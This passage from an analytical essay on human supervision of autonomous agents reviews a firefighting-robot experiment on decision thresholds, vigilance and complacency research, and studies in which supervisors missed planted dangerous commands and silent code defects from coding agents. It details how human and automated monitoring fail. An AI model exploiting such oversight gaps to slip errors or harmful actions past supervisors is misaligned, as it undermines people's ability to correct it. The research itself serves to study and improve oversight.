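- 0.814 × 15 + 0.186 × 5 = 13.1 per cent of the more autonomous robot's.

The agreement rate would be 92 per cent for the first robot and 87 per cent for the second, although the supervisors treated both exactly the same way.

Stated agreement is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many opportunities people had to intervene. But people may only have thought that the 5.0 threshold was too high. A supervisor who wants the robot to make every decision scoring up to 4.2 would object to it making one that scores 4.8, even without a general wish to be more involved.

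The cautious robot had the opposite fault, since it passed decisions between 3.5 and 4.2 to the supervisor that it could have made itself. People apparently minded this less, which fits with a wish for involvement. But correcting the cautious robot meant giving a moral decision to a machine, and many people may have found it easier to decide themselves. A third robot with a threshold of, say, 2.0 would be a better test. People should like it even more than the cautious robot if they want more involvement, but less if they only want a sensible threshold. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that people would not like a robot that left nearly everything to them.

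The trust results are weaker than they may look in the table. Participants rated how well certain words described the robot, with words such as "ethical", "sincere" and "principled" for moral trust and words such as "reliable", "capable" and "skilled" for capacity trust. Only the difference in moral trust was significant, but at 0.37 points it was similar in size to the 0.27-point difference in capacity trust. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that autonomy affects only moral trust. Participants rated both robots highly on both scales, which Verhagen and colleagues attribute to the robots' consistent behaviour.

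At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed a difference between the robots and which one they would choose in real life. Only 38 of the 72 (52.78 per cent) had noticed a difference. This is surprising, since in a typical task the cautious robot would have asked for about nine decisions and the other for two or three. The buildings and victims also differed between the tasks, so some people may have attributed the difference to the situation. If half the supervisors in a fire service were equally unaware, a software update could raise a robot's threshold and they would not realise that it now consulted them less.

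Of the 38 participants who noticed the difference, 22 (57.89 per cent) preferred the cautious robot, 11 (28.95 per cent) preferred the more autonomous one and 5 (13.16 per cent) had no preference. Those 22 were 31 per cent of all 72 participants. If the 33 people with a preference had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. The people who noticed may also have been unusually attentive or keen to take part, in which case their preferences would be weak evidence of everyone else's.

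### What explaining the consequences changed

People who saw potential consequences overrode the robots more often. Their average rank for agreement rate was 59.0, compared with 78.1 for people who saw feature contributions and 80.3 for people who saw no added explanation. Both differences from the other two groups were significant. In a separate analysis of individual decisions, the differences came mainly from self-reallocations, which were more common than expected among people who saw the consequences and less common than expected among those who saw no added explanation.

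The effect on single decisions was small. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.086 between the kind of explanation and what the supervisor did. The test also makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treated about 1,900 decisions as independent when they came from only 72 people, each of whom made around 26. The comparison of agreement rates avoids this problem by using each person's overall rate with each robot, so it is better evidence that the explanation had an effect.

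With the more autonomous robot, the effect of seeing the consequences seemed to grow with a decision's moral sensitivity. Above a score of 4.1, people who saw the consequences took back a larger share of decisions as the score rose, while the share stayed flat in the other two groups. The cautious robot kept no decisions that scored above 3.5, and with it the groups differed only modestly. This is consistent with consequences mattering most for serious decisions.

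This pattern is promising, because a good explanation should make people intervene more when intervention is needed. But it comes from a graph that splits the decisions into narrow bands of sensitivity, with an average of 25 decisions per band for each kind of explanation, and sometimes as few as 12. Verhagen and colleagues did not report a statistical test of the rise. They tested whether the explanations' effect on the agreement rate depended on which robot people were supervising, and found no significant evidence that it did (*p* = 0.22).

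Seeing the consequences also led people to take back more decisions in most of the bands below 4.2, where intervention was unnecessary by the researchers' standard. In signal detection terms, both the hit rate and the false alarm rate probably went up, but the agreement rate does not distinguish between the two. Verhagen and colleagues treat the lower agreement among people who saw the consequences as a good sign, because it means they were not passively complying. They also treat the higher agreement with the cautious robot as a good sign. Both interpretations may be right, but checking them requires knowing which overrides were justified.

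The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they agreed with the robot's allocations overall, even though people who saw the consequences changed more of them. Perhaps these people didn't mind an allocation that they could change with one click.

#### Did people take on more responsibility?

Verhagen and colleagues believe that seeing the consequences reminded people of their responsibility to prevent bad outcomes. The chart also made supervisors aware of the likely results of their choices, which philosophers often require for moral responsibility. One interviewee who saw the consequences took over a decision because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Another, who had no added explanation, "did not understand how the sensitivity was calculated" and judged each situation separately.

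The researchers grouped the reasons that people gave for taking decisions back:

| Reason for taking a decision back | No added explanation | Feature contributions | Potential consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance and safety | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The robot's capability and alignment | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Human control and responsibility | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Interviewees who saw feature contributions mentioned control and responsibility almost as often as those who saw potential consequences, but only the consequences led people to intervene significantly more. These counts are weak evidence, since they come from 22 interviews spread over three groups, but they suggest that a sense of responsibility may not explain the difference. Seeing the consequences may simply have saved people work, since a supervisor who has just read what could go wrong with each option already has much of what they need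 to decide.

In a survey after each task, participants rated how morally responsible they held themselves and the robot for bad outcomes, such as losing victims or putting firefighters at risk. These ratings covered the whole task, so they can't show whether someone felt responsible for a particular rescue decision the robot had made, or whether people felt more responsible for the decisions they had taken over.

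The combined score is also puzzling. The researchers describe it as the average of the two ratings, each from 1 to 7. By that description, a supervisor who gives themselves a 7 and the robot a 1 scores 4, and so does a supervisor who gives themselves a 1 and the robot a 7. The score makes sense only if the researchers reversed the second rating before averaging, which they do not mention.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that their findings "demonstrate" that people take on greater moral responsibility when robots explain potential consequences. In his thesis summary, Verhagen writes "suggest", which is closer to what the experiment can support. People did take on more decisions, but the explanations had no significant effect on either kind of trust or on the overall score for human control. The researchers had expected that score to be higher when robots explained potential consequences.

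### The control score

The researchers calculated how much meaningful human control each participant had over each robot. They adapted a method called the cascade, which comes from research on automated driving, where it can show, for example, how little control an inattentive driver has over a car that they may have to take over. The firefighting version combines five measures:

- *a*, operational control, from seven survey questions on matters such as time pressure, keeping an overview and discomfort with one's decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues had used this survey in their triage study.
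- *b*, involvement, the share of questions about the situation that the participant answered correctly during the pauses, such as how many victims were already safe.
- *c*, understanding of the robot, the share of correct answers about what the robot had found, how it allocated decisions and what it would do next.
- *d*, interaction, the share of decisions on which the participant behaved correctly by the researchers' standard.
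- *e*, understanding of moral responsibility, from the two ratings given after the task.

The researchers converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them in four steps. They took the lower of *a* and *b*, then the lower of *c* and *d*, then the lower of those two results, and finally the lower of that and *e*. The order makes no difference, because the result is always the lowest of the five:

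control score = min(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*).

A hypothetical supervisor might have values of 0.60 for operational control, 0.75 for involvement, 0.50 for understanding of the robot, 0.40 for interaction and 0.70 for responsibility.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(0.60, 0.75) | 0.60 |
| 2 | min(0.50, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| 3 | min(0.60, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| 4 | min(0.40, 0.70) | 0.40 |

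The control score is 0.40, although the average of the five measures is 0.59. If the supervisor learned to follow the situation perfectly, the score would stay at 0.40. If they improved their interaction to 0.90, the score would rise only to 0.50, because their understanding of the robot would then be the lowest measure.

Using the minimum makes sense because an average would hide the failure of a supervisor who follows everything but never acts in time, and so is not in control. But the final score doesn't show what went wrong. When Verhagen and colleagues discussed the method with five experts in 2024, all of them agreed that the individual scores are more informative. The overloaded supervisor in Verhagen's example scores zero overall but has a problem only with interaction. An inexperienced supervisor who scores 2 out of 5 may be harder to help, because their scores for interaction, understanding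 of the robot and understanding of responsibility are all low.

#### What the scores of 47 and 51 per cent mean

The average control score was 46.90 per cent with the more autonomous robot and 50.58 per cent with the cautious one, with standard deviations of 11.97 and 10.46 points. Verhagen and colleagues describe this as moderate control with room for improvement. The score is the lowest of five imperfect measurements, so it tends to be low even when nothing in particular is wrong, and a score near 50 per cent does not mean that supervisors had about half of the control they should have. If all five measures averaged 70 per cent and varied independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average score would be about 58 per cent.

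Understanding of the robot was the lowest measure most often, in 39.46 per cent of cases. Involvement and operational control each accounted for 19.05 per cent, understanding of responsibility for 12.24 per cent and interaction for 10.20 per cent. (These percentages count ties more than once.)

Supervisors' scores on the questions about each robot are weak evidence that they misunderstood how it allocated decisions. Only two of the questions were about the robot's allocation rule. Four tested whether people remembered where it had found particular victims, such as which office the mildly injured older woman was in. Someone could understand the threshold perfectly and still score low by forgetting where the victims were. Each participant answered eight questions about the robot per task, so one more correct answer was worth 12.5 points, over three times the average difference between the two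 robots.

The cautious robot's higher score also comes partly from the way interaction was scored. Its supervisors could not miss a decision that should have been theirs, so someone who never changed an allocation would have had a perfect interaction score with this robot but missed several decisions with the more autonomous one. Preventing these misses is an advantage of a lower threshold, but the higher score doesn't show that the cautious robot made anyone more attentive.

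The scoring of the cautious robot's supervisors is also a little strange. If a supervisor gave a decision that scored 3.8 back to the robot, the researchers counted this as an inefficient intervention, even though the 4.2 standard allowed the robot to make that decision.

With the more autonomous robot, interaction was the lowest measure in only 18.92 per cent of cases, even though people left almost three quarters of the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 unclaimed. This is because supervisors also got credit for decisions they rightly left alone. A supervisor who faced thirteen decisions, four of them in this range, and did nothing would have behaved correctly on nine, for an interaction score of 69 per cent and a hit rate of zero. In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues proposed scoring interaction by the hit rate and true discovery rate instead, which would have made the control score far more sensitive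 to missed decisions.

The individual measures do point to a drawback of the cautious robot. Operational control was the lowest measure in 26.03 per cent of cases with this robot, compared with 12.16 per cent with the other. Supervisors who had to make most of the decisions themselves probably felt more time pressure and found it harder to keep an overview. Interaction, by contrast, was the lowest measure in only 1.37 per cent of cases with the cautious robot and 18.92 per cent with the other. A lower threshold therefore seems to lead to fewer missed decisions but more strain on supervisors. Verhagen and colleagues think that training and more practice with the robot could reduce this strain.

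Something similar may have happened with the explanations. Interaction was the lowest measure in 4 per cent of cases among people who saw potential consequences, 10.42 per cent among those who saw feature contributions and 16.33 per cent among those who saw no added explanation. Operational control was the lowest in 24 per cent of cases in the first group and about 16.5 per cent in each of the other two. Each percentage represents a dozen cases or fewer, but they show how an explanation could improve people's interventions without changing the control score, if most people's scores were limited by their memory for victims and offices. The lack of a significant effect on control is therefore weak evidence that the explanations did not affect it.

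### The participants and the stakes

The researchers recruited participants from their university and personal contacts. Sixty-eight of the 72 were under 35, and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. They were laypeople, so the experiment doesn't show how often an experienced fire commander would take a decision back. A commander might recognise a dangerous situation sooner, but would also have a crew and a radio to attend to.

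Verhagen and colleagues reply that the experiment had to take place in person, which made a larger and more varied sample impractical but kept participants more engaged than an online study would have. They also note that the participants differed in their attitudes to risk, technology and utilitarian ethics, which may matter more here than age or education. They argue that many kinds of work besides firefighting involve time pressure and high stakes. These are fair reasons to take the comparisons between robots and explanations seriously, but they give less reason to expect the 27 per cent figure to hold elsewhere, because it depends on how busy people are, how much they know and how much they have to lose.

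The stakes were low for participants. When they sent a crew into conditions that were too dangerous, the crew always turned back, so reckless decisions killed no firefighters. Most participants also rescued every victim, and nobody rescued fewer than 82 per cent. The survey question about responsibility for bad outcomes was therefore largely hypothetical for most of them.

Neither the robot's threshold nor the kind of explanation significantly affected the share of victims rescued. Verhagen and colleagues had designed the tasks so that most people would succeed, because large differences in success might have affected trust. This left very little room for one arrangement to save more people than another. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who take decisions back make better ones than the robot would have, or whether leaving those decisions to the robot does harm.

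The tasks were also short. Verhagen lists single interactions of 10 to 15 minutes among the limitations of his research, along with simplified robots and the difficulty of recruiting and training enough experts. A supervisor who works with the same robot for months might learn where its scores are unreliable and intervene more often, or might see it make hundreds of sensible decisions and stop reading its messages.

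## Why people miss the decisions that need them

A supervisor who has stopped reading the robot's messages will miss even the decisions they would have wanted to make. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1940s and found several causes. People's attention declines over a long watch. They check a machine less once it has worked steadily for a while, and they lose track of work they no longer do themselves. They also miss more errors when errors are rare, which is partly reasonable.

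### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for hours over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

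In Mackworth's "Clock Test", published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial in small regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to report the jump. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*, detection fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then continued to fall more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments with other tasks confirmed the decline. It is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

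In these experiments, false alarms often fell along with hits, so people who detected fewer signals had not necessarily become worse at seeing them. Signal detection theory distinguishes between an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from noise) and their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a signal). In many vigilance studies, sensitivity held steady and the criterion rose, perhaps because participants learned how rare signals were. Sensitivity fell mainly in very demanding tasks, where the signals were hard to make out or events followed each other quickly.

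Much of this may not apply to someone supervising an agent. Jack Adams and colleagues gave people complex displays with between 6 and 36 places where a signal could appear, and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. The signals in vigilance experiments are also brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts them with the images that radiologists and baggage screeners examine, which stay on the screen until the person moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen, so a programmer who overlooks the danger in one has had as long as they wanted to read it. The firefighting robot's message about a decision it is keeping is more like the brief signals, because it is useful only until the robot acts.

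Supervisors took back only 27 per cent of the decisions that should have been theirs. A decline in vigilance probably explains little of this, because the firefighting tasks lasted fifteen minutes at most and kept people busy. Such a decline would matter more on a long shift with little to do. Another finding in the same chapter may be more relevant to AI agents. People detect fewer signals when there are more harmless events per minute, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. An agent that announces every trivial decision therefore makes the important ones harder to notice.

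### Complacency about a steady machine

Pilots and accident investigators talked about "complacency" in automated cockpits well before anyone measured its effects. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence, from two experiments with forty people. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the first of these experiments in more detail.

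Twenty-four adults used a flight simulation on a computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The computer missed some of them, and the participant then had ten seconds to notice and press a key. A green "OK" light stayed on when the computer missed a fault, so only the gauge showed the fault.

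For half of the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some, and 9 for others. For the other half, the computer alternated between catching 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

The two halves started out about equally good at catching what the computer missed. From the second block onwards, people with the changeable computer did significantly better, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80 per cent of its misses. Detection stayed low among people with the steady computer. Surprisingly, their detection rate did not differ significantly whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven. When the computer stopped catching faults altogether for the last twenty minutes, these people improved but never caught up.

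In the second experiment, people who had nothing to do except monitor the gauges caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency seems to occur only when other work competes for attention, as it usually does for supervisors.

The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often they should have looked. Someone who seldom checks a reliable gauge may be dividing their time well, and the experimenters had told people to focus on steering and fuel. But both groups had the same instructions, and their computers missed the same number of faults on average (4.5 per block), so the difference between the groups must come from the steadiness of one group's computer. If the people with the steady computer were dividing their time well, it is hard to see why the others should have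 checked more.

Designers normally want an agent to be consistent, but a consistent agent gives its supervisor fewer reminders that it makes mistakes.

### Losing track of the work

Even a conscientious supervisor may understand a situation less well when somebody else is doing the work. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. Some participants made every decision themselves, some left every decision to the program, and others shared control with it to varying degrees. The program then failed, and the participants had to continue without it.

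People with poorer situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on and what it implied) took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on their level of control. Those who had left the work to the program could still perceive the relevant facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

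Their experiment shows slow recovery from a failure that everyone knew about, which is not quite the same as missing an error. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, comes closer to what supervisors of AI agents do. It tested people on websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate visitors, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

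Averaged over all 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but by their own figures it helped in ten, made no difference in four and did harm in two.

The participants' awareness did not improve in the same way. When supervising, they said they had noticed no manipulation 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. People often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. But some of the drop in awareness may be harmless, because a person watching an agent go straight past a misleading button has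 less reason to notice the button.

The results look worse when the manipulations are split by whether the agent could handle them by itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided eleven of the sixteen manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

| Average share of people who avoided the manipulation | Working alone | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven tasks that Operator handled by itself | 90% | 98% |
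| Five tasks in which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

Supervisors therefore did very well when the agent needed no help, but when it needed a person's judgement they went along with the manipulation almost half the time. That was still better than they managed alone, so these manipulations were probably difficult to spot. The results for individual tasks mean little, because only about eleven people did each task in each condition, and people watching a recording could not take over as they could from a real agent.

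### Missing what is rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

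This looks like inattention, but a perfectly attentive person should also miss more errors when errors are rare. Signal detection theory shows why.

Suppose we could score how suspicious each of an agent's decisions looks to the supervisor. Sound decisions score 0 on average and wrong ones score *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This *d′* is the supervisor's sensitivity. At 0 they cannot tell wrong decisions from sound ones, and at 3 they seldom confuse them. At 1.5 they can often tell, but many sound decisions look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

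The supervisor has to choose how suspicious a decision must look before they step in. If *b* is again the base rate, the share of decisions that are wrong, the best cut-off is the point where

likelihood ratio = ((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an impression is if the decision is wrong than if it is sound. With these bell curves, the cut-off on the scale of suspicion is

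cut-off = ln(likelihood ratio) ÷ *d′* + *d′* ÷ 2.

Suppose *d′* is 1.5 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the supervisor should step in when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45, even if their impression somewhat favours the decision being sound. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the threshold rises to 99 ÷ 20 = 4.95, so the supervisor should wait for much stronger evidence of a fault.

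| | Base rate of 10% | Base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 0.22 | 1.82 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 38% |
| False alarm rate | 41% | 3.5% |
| Errors caught in 1,000 decisions | 90 of 100 | about 4 of 10 |
| Needless interventions in 1,000 decisions | about 372 | about 34 |

The supervisor in the second column is as perceptive as the one in the first and cares as much about misses, but lets 62 per cent of the errors through. With the lower cut-off, they would catch about five more errors in a thousand decisions but step in needlessly about 375 more times. If one miss counts as much as 20 needless interventions, catching five more errors justifies only about 100 of them. Some misses therefore result from sensible caution about stepping in, and would happen even if the supervisor always paid attention.

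At a base rate of 1 per cent, a miss would have to be 220 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the lower cut-off. That could easily be true when a miss means sending a crew into a building about to collapse, but hardly when it means a bad edit that a programmer can undo.

#### Caution or a wandering mind?

People do seem to become more cautious when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large criterion shift of 1.80 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were.

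The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the qualifying results lacked usable data. The analysis also does not show that people shift by the right amount. A radiologist who becomes more reluctant to report cancer because it is rare may be far too reluctant, given the harm of missing one.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect when people judge things that vary by degree. David Levari and colleagues found that when a category becomes rarer and people get no feedback on their judgements, they start to include milder cases in it. In one experiment, people judged whether research proposals were ethical. Supervisors who decide which choices are too morally sensitive for a robot are in much the same position, because sensitivity varies by degree and they rarely learn whether they were right. As serious decisions become rarer, these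 supervisors might start to claim trivial ones.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) is the best challenge to the view that caution explains most misses. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for some participants and 50 per cent for the rest. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task or about something else. When the T was present, participants' minds wandered more in the group that saw it rarely, and people whose minds were wandering missed more targets. In most of the statistical comparisons, how often the T appeared did little more to explain misses once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

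Dewis and colleagues did not expect so strong a result, and they conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. The differences between their best models were small, and their main regression still showed a direct effect. They also gave participants no feedback, to avoid revealing that mind wandering was associated with mistakes. Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that the lack of feedback would have weakened the shift towards caution, so that mind wandering explained more of rarity's effect.

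The two causes can make each other worse. If distraction halved a supervisor's *d′* from 1.5 to 0.75, then at a base rate of 1 per cent they would catch only about 4 per cent of errors, even with the best cut-off. This is because a supervisor who can barely tell good decisions from bad ones, and knows that nearly all are good, has little reason to step in.

### Dangerous commands among harmless ones

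In August 2026 Anthropic published a much larger test, with 1,053 paid professional testers who used its coding agent. The testers believed they were taking part in a general coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

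The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures for how often each caught what the other missed imply the following counts:

| | Tester refused the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

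The testers added almost nothing to the check, even though people and machines often make different mistakes, which is a common argument for using both. The check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. At their overall rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they refused only 6.

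Sensible caution probably doesn't explain such a low figure. A clearly dangerous command should be easy to tell from a harmless one, so a tester who reads it should have a high *d′*. With a *d′* of 3, a base rate of 1 per cent and misses 20 times as bad as false alarms, the best cut-off catches about 83 per cent of errors. Most testers presumably didn't read the command properly, didn't understand it, or didn't care what it would do. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which would help to separate a general reluctance to refuse from an inability to tell the commands apart.

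The rate also fell over a session. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Fading attention, complacency and a growing belief that dangerous commands are rare would all produce this fall, and we cannot tell from the experiment which of them did. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

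The rate for programmers in general may not be 13.6 per cent. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether the same people would miss a second one or become more careful after catching the first. Anthropic also makes the automated check, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

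Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The difference agrees with the experiment, but users choose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

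### Errors that pass the checks

Reading every command would not be enough if people did not know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the automated tests fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect and passed the tests. The code had to pass the tests before participants could move on, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

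Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified the visible defects but give no equivalent rate. The two rates would not be directly comparable anyway, because nobody could finish a task while the tests were still failing.

Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so rare errors cannot explain these misses. Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it could not have exposed the defect.

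| How far participants got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test of this kind.

One task shows how a reasonable check can fail. The agent had to write a function to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and the agent's code would show the full charge. Nine of twelve participants caught this defect, but only one of twelve caught an error that merged two classes in a timetable if one began exactly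 when the other ended.

Participants' confidence ratings gave almost no indication of whether they had missed the silent defect. They rated their confidence in 43 of the tasks where they missed it, and chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those (79 per cent). In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. The time they took was much more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself.

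More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. Many participants had trouble telling these errors from correct work (low sensitivity, in signal detection terms), so objecting more readily would mostly have produced more false alarms.

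After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They were no more likely to do extra checking (about 92 per cent in both rounds), but they were better at recognising the defects they came across. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap". Average confidence hardly changed. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

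A visible failure had a less lasting effect, if any. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. This could mean that complacency returns after a single success, but the second figure comes from only six people, and across all tasks participants were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

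## Why people who see a problem may still not step in

A supervisor who suspects that the robot has misjudged a rescue still has to decide whether to do anything about it. Their own judgement may be worse than the robot's, and stepping in takes time and effort. If only the outcome matters, it makes sense to overrule the robot when

(*A* − *P*) × *L* > *c*.

Here *A* is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *P* is the chance that the person's decision would be wrong, *L* is the harm a wrong decision does, and *c* is the burden of delay and effort. A system that has learned to defer makes a similar comparison before it hands over a case.

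*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three ways of getting this choice wrong. People may not realise they have a choice, may misjudge how well each option would turn out, or may knowingly take the worse one. But some people who have doubts and do nothing are making the right choice.

### When it is right to hold back

Suppose a robot has to choose between sending a crew in and holding it back. It chooses wrongly in 10 of every 100 rescues, and its supervisor would choose wrongly in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the 100 rescues divide up as follows:

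| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Robot wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The supervisor and the robot disagree in 26 rescues, and the robot is right in 18 of those. The supervisor's doubt raises the chance that the robot is wrong from 10 to 31 per cent, but the supervisor is still more likely to be wrong than the robot. If a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, leaving the robot alone does 31 units of harm on average, while overruling it does 69 units plus any harm from the delay. Overruling the robot at every disagreement would double the number of wrong decisions.

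Better information can reverse this. If the crew outside has just reported a much higher temperature than the robot's sensor shows, the robot's usual error rate no longer applies.

In the firefighting simulation, the supervisor can also claim the decision, consider it properly and then choose what the robot would have chosen. The only drawback is the delay. This would satisfy people who think that a person should make such decisions even if a machine would make them slightly better. The 4.2 standard assumes something like this, but the formula above does not include it.

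### Trust and self-confidence

People rarely know *A* or *P*, so they go by how much they trust the machine and how confident they are in themselves. Neville Moray and John Lee studied this in the early 1990s. Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which participants could leave the work to three automatic controllers or do it by hand.

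Lee found that a model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the controllers. In simplified form, the model is

use now = *a* × use just before + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias.

The first term means that people change their habits slowly. Suppose *a* is 0.7, *b* is 10 percentage points and the bias is 15 points. Someone who trusts the controllers one point more than themselves will settle at about 83 per cent automatic control. If a fault then lowers their trust to one point below their self-confidence, their use of automatic control falls to 63 per cent in the next trial and 49 per cent in the one after, and eventually settles at 17 per cent. Trust also took several trials to respond fully to a fault in Lee's first experiment. A supervisor can therefore have good reason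 to doubt a system and still leave it running for some time.

The model's success is partly due to that first term, since what people did a moment ago usually predicts well what they will do next. We therefore can't attribute the whole 60.9 to 86.5 per cent to trust and self-confidence.

Some of the operators hardly switched between manual and automatic control at all. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that when a disturbance made manual control of the simulated plant difficult, very few operators turned to the automatic controllers. They carried on by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Effort doesn't explain this, because switching took no more keystrokes than a manual command. But operators did take over when a fault made automatic control impossible.

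These operators were biased towards doing the work themselves, whereas most people worry that we will leave too much to AI. One possible reason is that they couldn't see how well a controller would perform while it was switched off. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust doesn't fully recover after a machine improves. They also describe how small differences in trust can grow. Someone who starts out slightly trusting uses the machine, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone slightly more sceptical takes manual control and doesn't see how well it works. People can therefore end up using either full automation or none.

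A supervisor of the firefighting robot, by contrast, starts with the robot in charge. If people tend to stick with whichever arrangement they have, supervisors would tend to leave decisions with the robot. The pasteurisation experiments give some reason to hope that people will step in when a failure is obvious, but the robot's mistakes are seldom so obvious.

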